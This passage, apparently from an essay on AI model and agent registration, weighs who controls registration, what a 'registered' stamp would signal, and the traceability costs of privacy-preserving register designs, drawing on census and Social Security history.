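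They also want countries to recognise one another's registrations. This could matter more to a small company than the length of the form. If 30 countries each required 40 hours of work, the three employees would spend 1,200 hours, nearly a quarter of their combined working year, on one model.

These answers work well for a register of frontier models, but less well for one that also covers fine-tuned models and deployments, because most of those belong to smaller companies.

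### Who decides what may be published?

If unregistered models are banned, an official can keep a model off the market by refusing or delaying its registration. China's regulator already reviews the political content of chatbots before launch. A developer might also have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example after training a model to answer questions that the government forbids.

McKernon and colleagues reply that their register would include no licences or compulsory safety standards, and deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They do list licences, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off-switches among its possible later uses, but this is consistent with their reply because they would add such rules only if evidence showed a need. However, a register's designers can't bind later governments, as the history of the Social Security number shows.

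Among advocates of a register, Hadfield and colleagues argue that it is not democratically legitimate for company executives alone to have full information about such consequential technology, and McKernon and colleagues expect that better information would let governments act earlier and more gently. These are good reasons to give governments information, but doing so doesn't require giving a registrar the power to refuse registration.

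A law could separate the two by making a registration valid as soon as the developer submits a complete form and letting only a court cancel it. A dangerous model might then stay legal for some days while a judge considered the case. The registrar could also accept a pseudonym with a working contact address. This would protect a dissident developer, but investigators would have nobody to summon if the address stopped working.

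### What would a "registered" stamp mean?

McKernon and colleagues suggest that registered developers could display a "stamp of approval", and compare it to the padlock that browsers show for secure websites. Such a stamp could mislead people, as the padlock can. The padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, so a fraudulent shop can have one too. A patient who sees the stamp on a medical chatbot might believe that officials have tested its advice, when they have only received a form.

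People can also copy a number without understanding it. In 1938 an American wallet manufacturer put a sample Social Security card in its wallets. The card showed the real number of an executive's secretary. By 1943, 5,755 people were using the number as their own, according to the Social Security Administration.

McKernon and colleagues propose digital certificates, a public search page and a campaign to teach people how to check a model, all to counter forgery. They also want government staff to run the register because outside firms may have conflicts of interest, and they cite the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They would require safety tests for registration once good enough tests exist. This would make the stamp more meaningful but also turn the register into something close to a licensing system. Until tests are required, the stamp should read "registered,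 not tested".

### Safer designs and what they cost

Four designs would reduce these dangers, and each makes tracing harder in a different way.

| Design | Main protection | Cost in traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Public and confidential tiers | Competitors and criminals can't read sensitive details | Victims and journalists need an official's help |
| Local registers with a shared index | A thief who breaks into one register gets only part of the data | Recalls and searches depend on many offices |
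| Separate numbers for separate uses | Shops and offices can't combine their records about one person | Repeated misuse is harder to notice |
| Proofs that reveal one fact | A shop never receives the owner's identity | The shop can't name the owner if something goes wrong |

McKernon and colleagues propose tiered access, in which anyone could check whether a developer had registered a model but only approved officials could read the rest of the register. A patient harmed by a chatbot could confirm that its model was registered but not find out which other clinics used it.

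Tiers offer little protection against the government itself. Seltzer and Anderson note that the United States set aside census confidentiality by law in both world wars. Even before the second law reached Congress, the director of the Census Bureau was willing to help defence officials check confidential information on individual Japanese Americans.

Local registers protect better against a thief than against a government that can give orders to every office. The shared index would contain only each system's number and the office that holds its entry, so someone who stole the index would not get the entries themselves. Seltzer and Anderson say the Netherlands now keeps its population register decentralised as a safeguard, but the Dutch registers were already local in 1941. By early May of that year, only 12 of 1,050 municipalities had failed to report on their Jewish residents, and Tammes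 found no sign of sabotage in any of the 12.

Separate offices would also slow recalls. If a warning about Plover had to pass through 50 offices, and each had a 95 per cent chance of acting within a day, the chance that all 50 would do so would be 8 per cent. On average, two or three offices would be late.

Separate numbers would prevent a pharmacy and an insurer from matching their records about Jaan. The registrar could compute a different code for each service:

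service code = hash(secret key ∥ agent code ∥ name of the service)

The calculation needs a secret key because otherwise anyone could run all one billion possible Estonian agent codes through it and find Jaan's in less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

Giving an agent a separate code for each organisation it deals with can hide repeated misconduct. If an agent placed three false orders with each of ten shops, the police would receive 30 complaints about one agent under a single number. With separate codes, they would see three complaints about each of what looked like ten different agents, and might investigate none of them.

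A court could keep the secret key and use it to connect the codes when the police had good evidence. Seltzer and Anderson describe a stricter safeguard, used in a survey on a sensitive topic. The researchers kept answers and names in separate files and stored the file that linked them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. An AI register that did the same would also block ordinary criminal investigations.

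A zero-knowledge proof could reveal even less. When his mother's robot orders groceries, its agent could prove that a registered owner has allowed purchases of up to €20 without identifying her. This proof would need much less computation than the proofs about whole models in *AI Identification*, because a permission is tiny compared with a model's weights.

If the agent still ordered the wrong goods, the shop would have a valid proof but not the owner's name. To make tracing possible, the agent could attach its owner's code in encrypted form, which a court could decrypt after a complaint. But whoever held the court's key could identify the owner behind every order. The law could split the key between a court, the registrar and a privacy authority, so that none of them could use it alone. A thief would then have to break into all three, but a government that controlled all three could still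 identify every owner.
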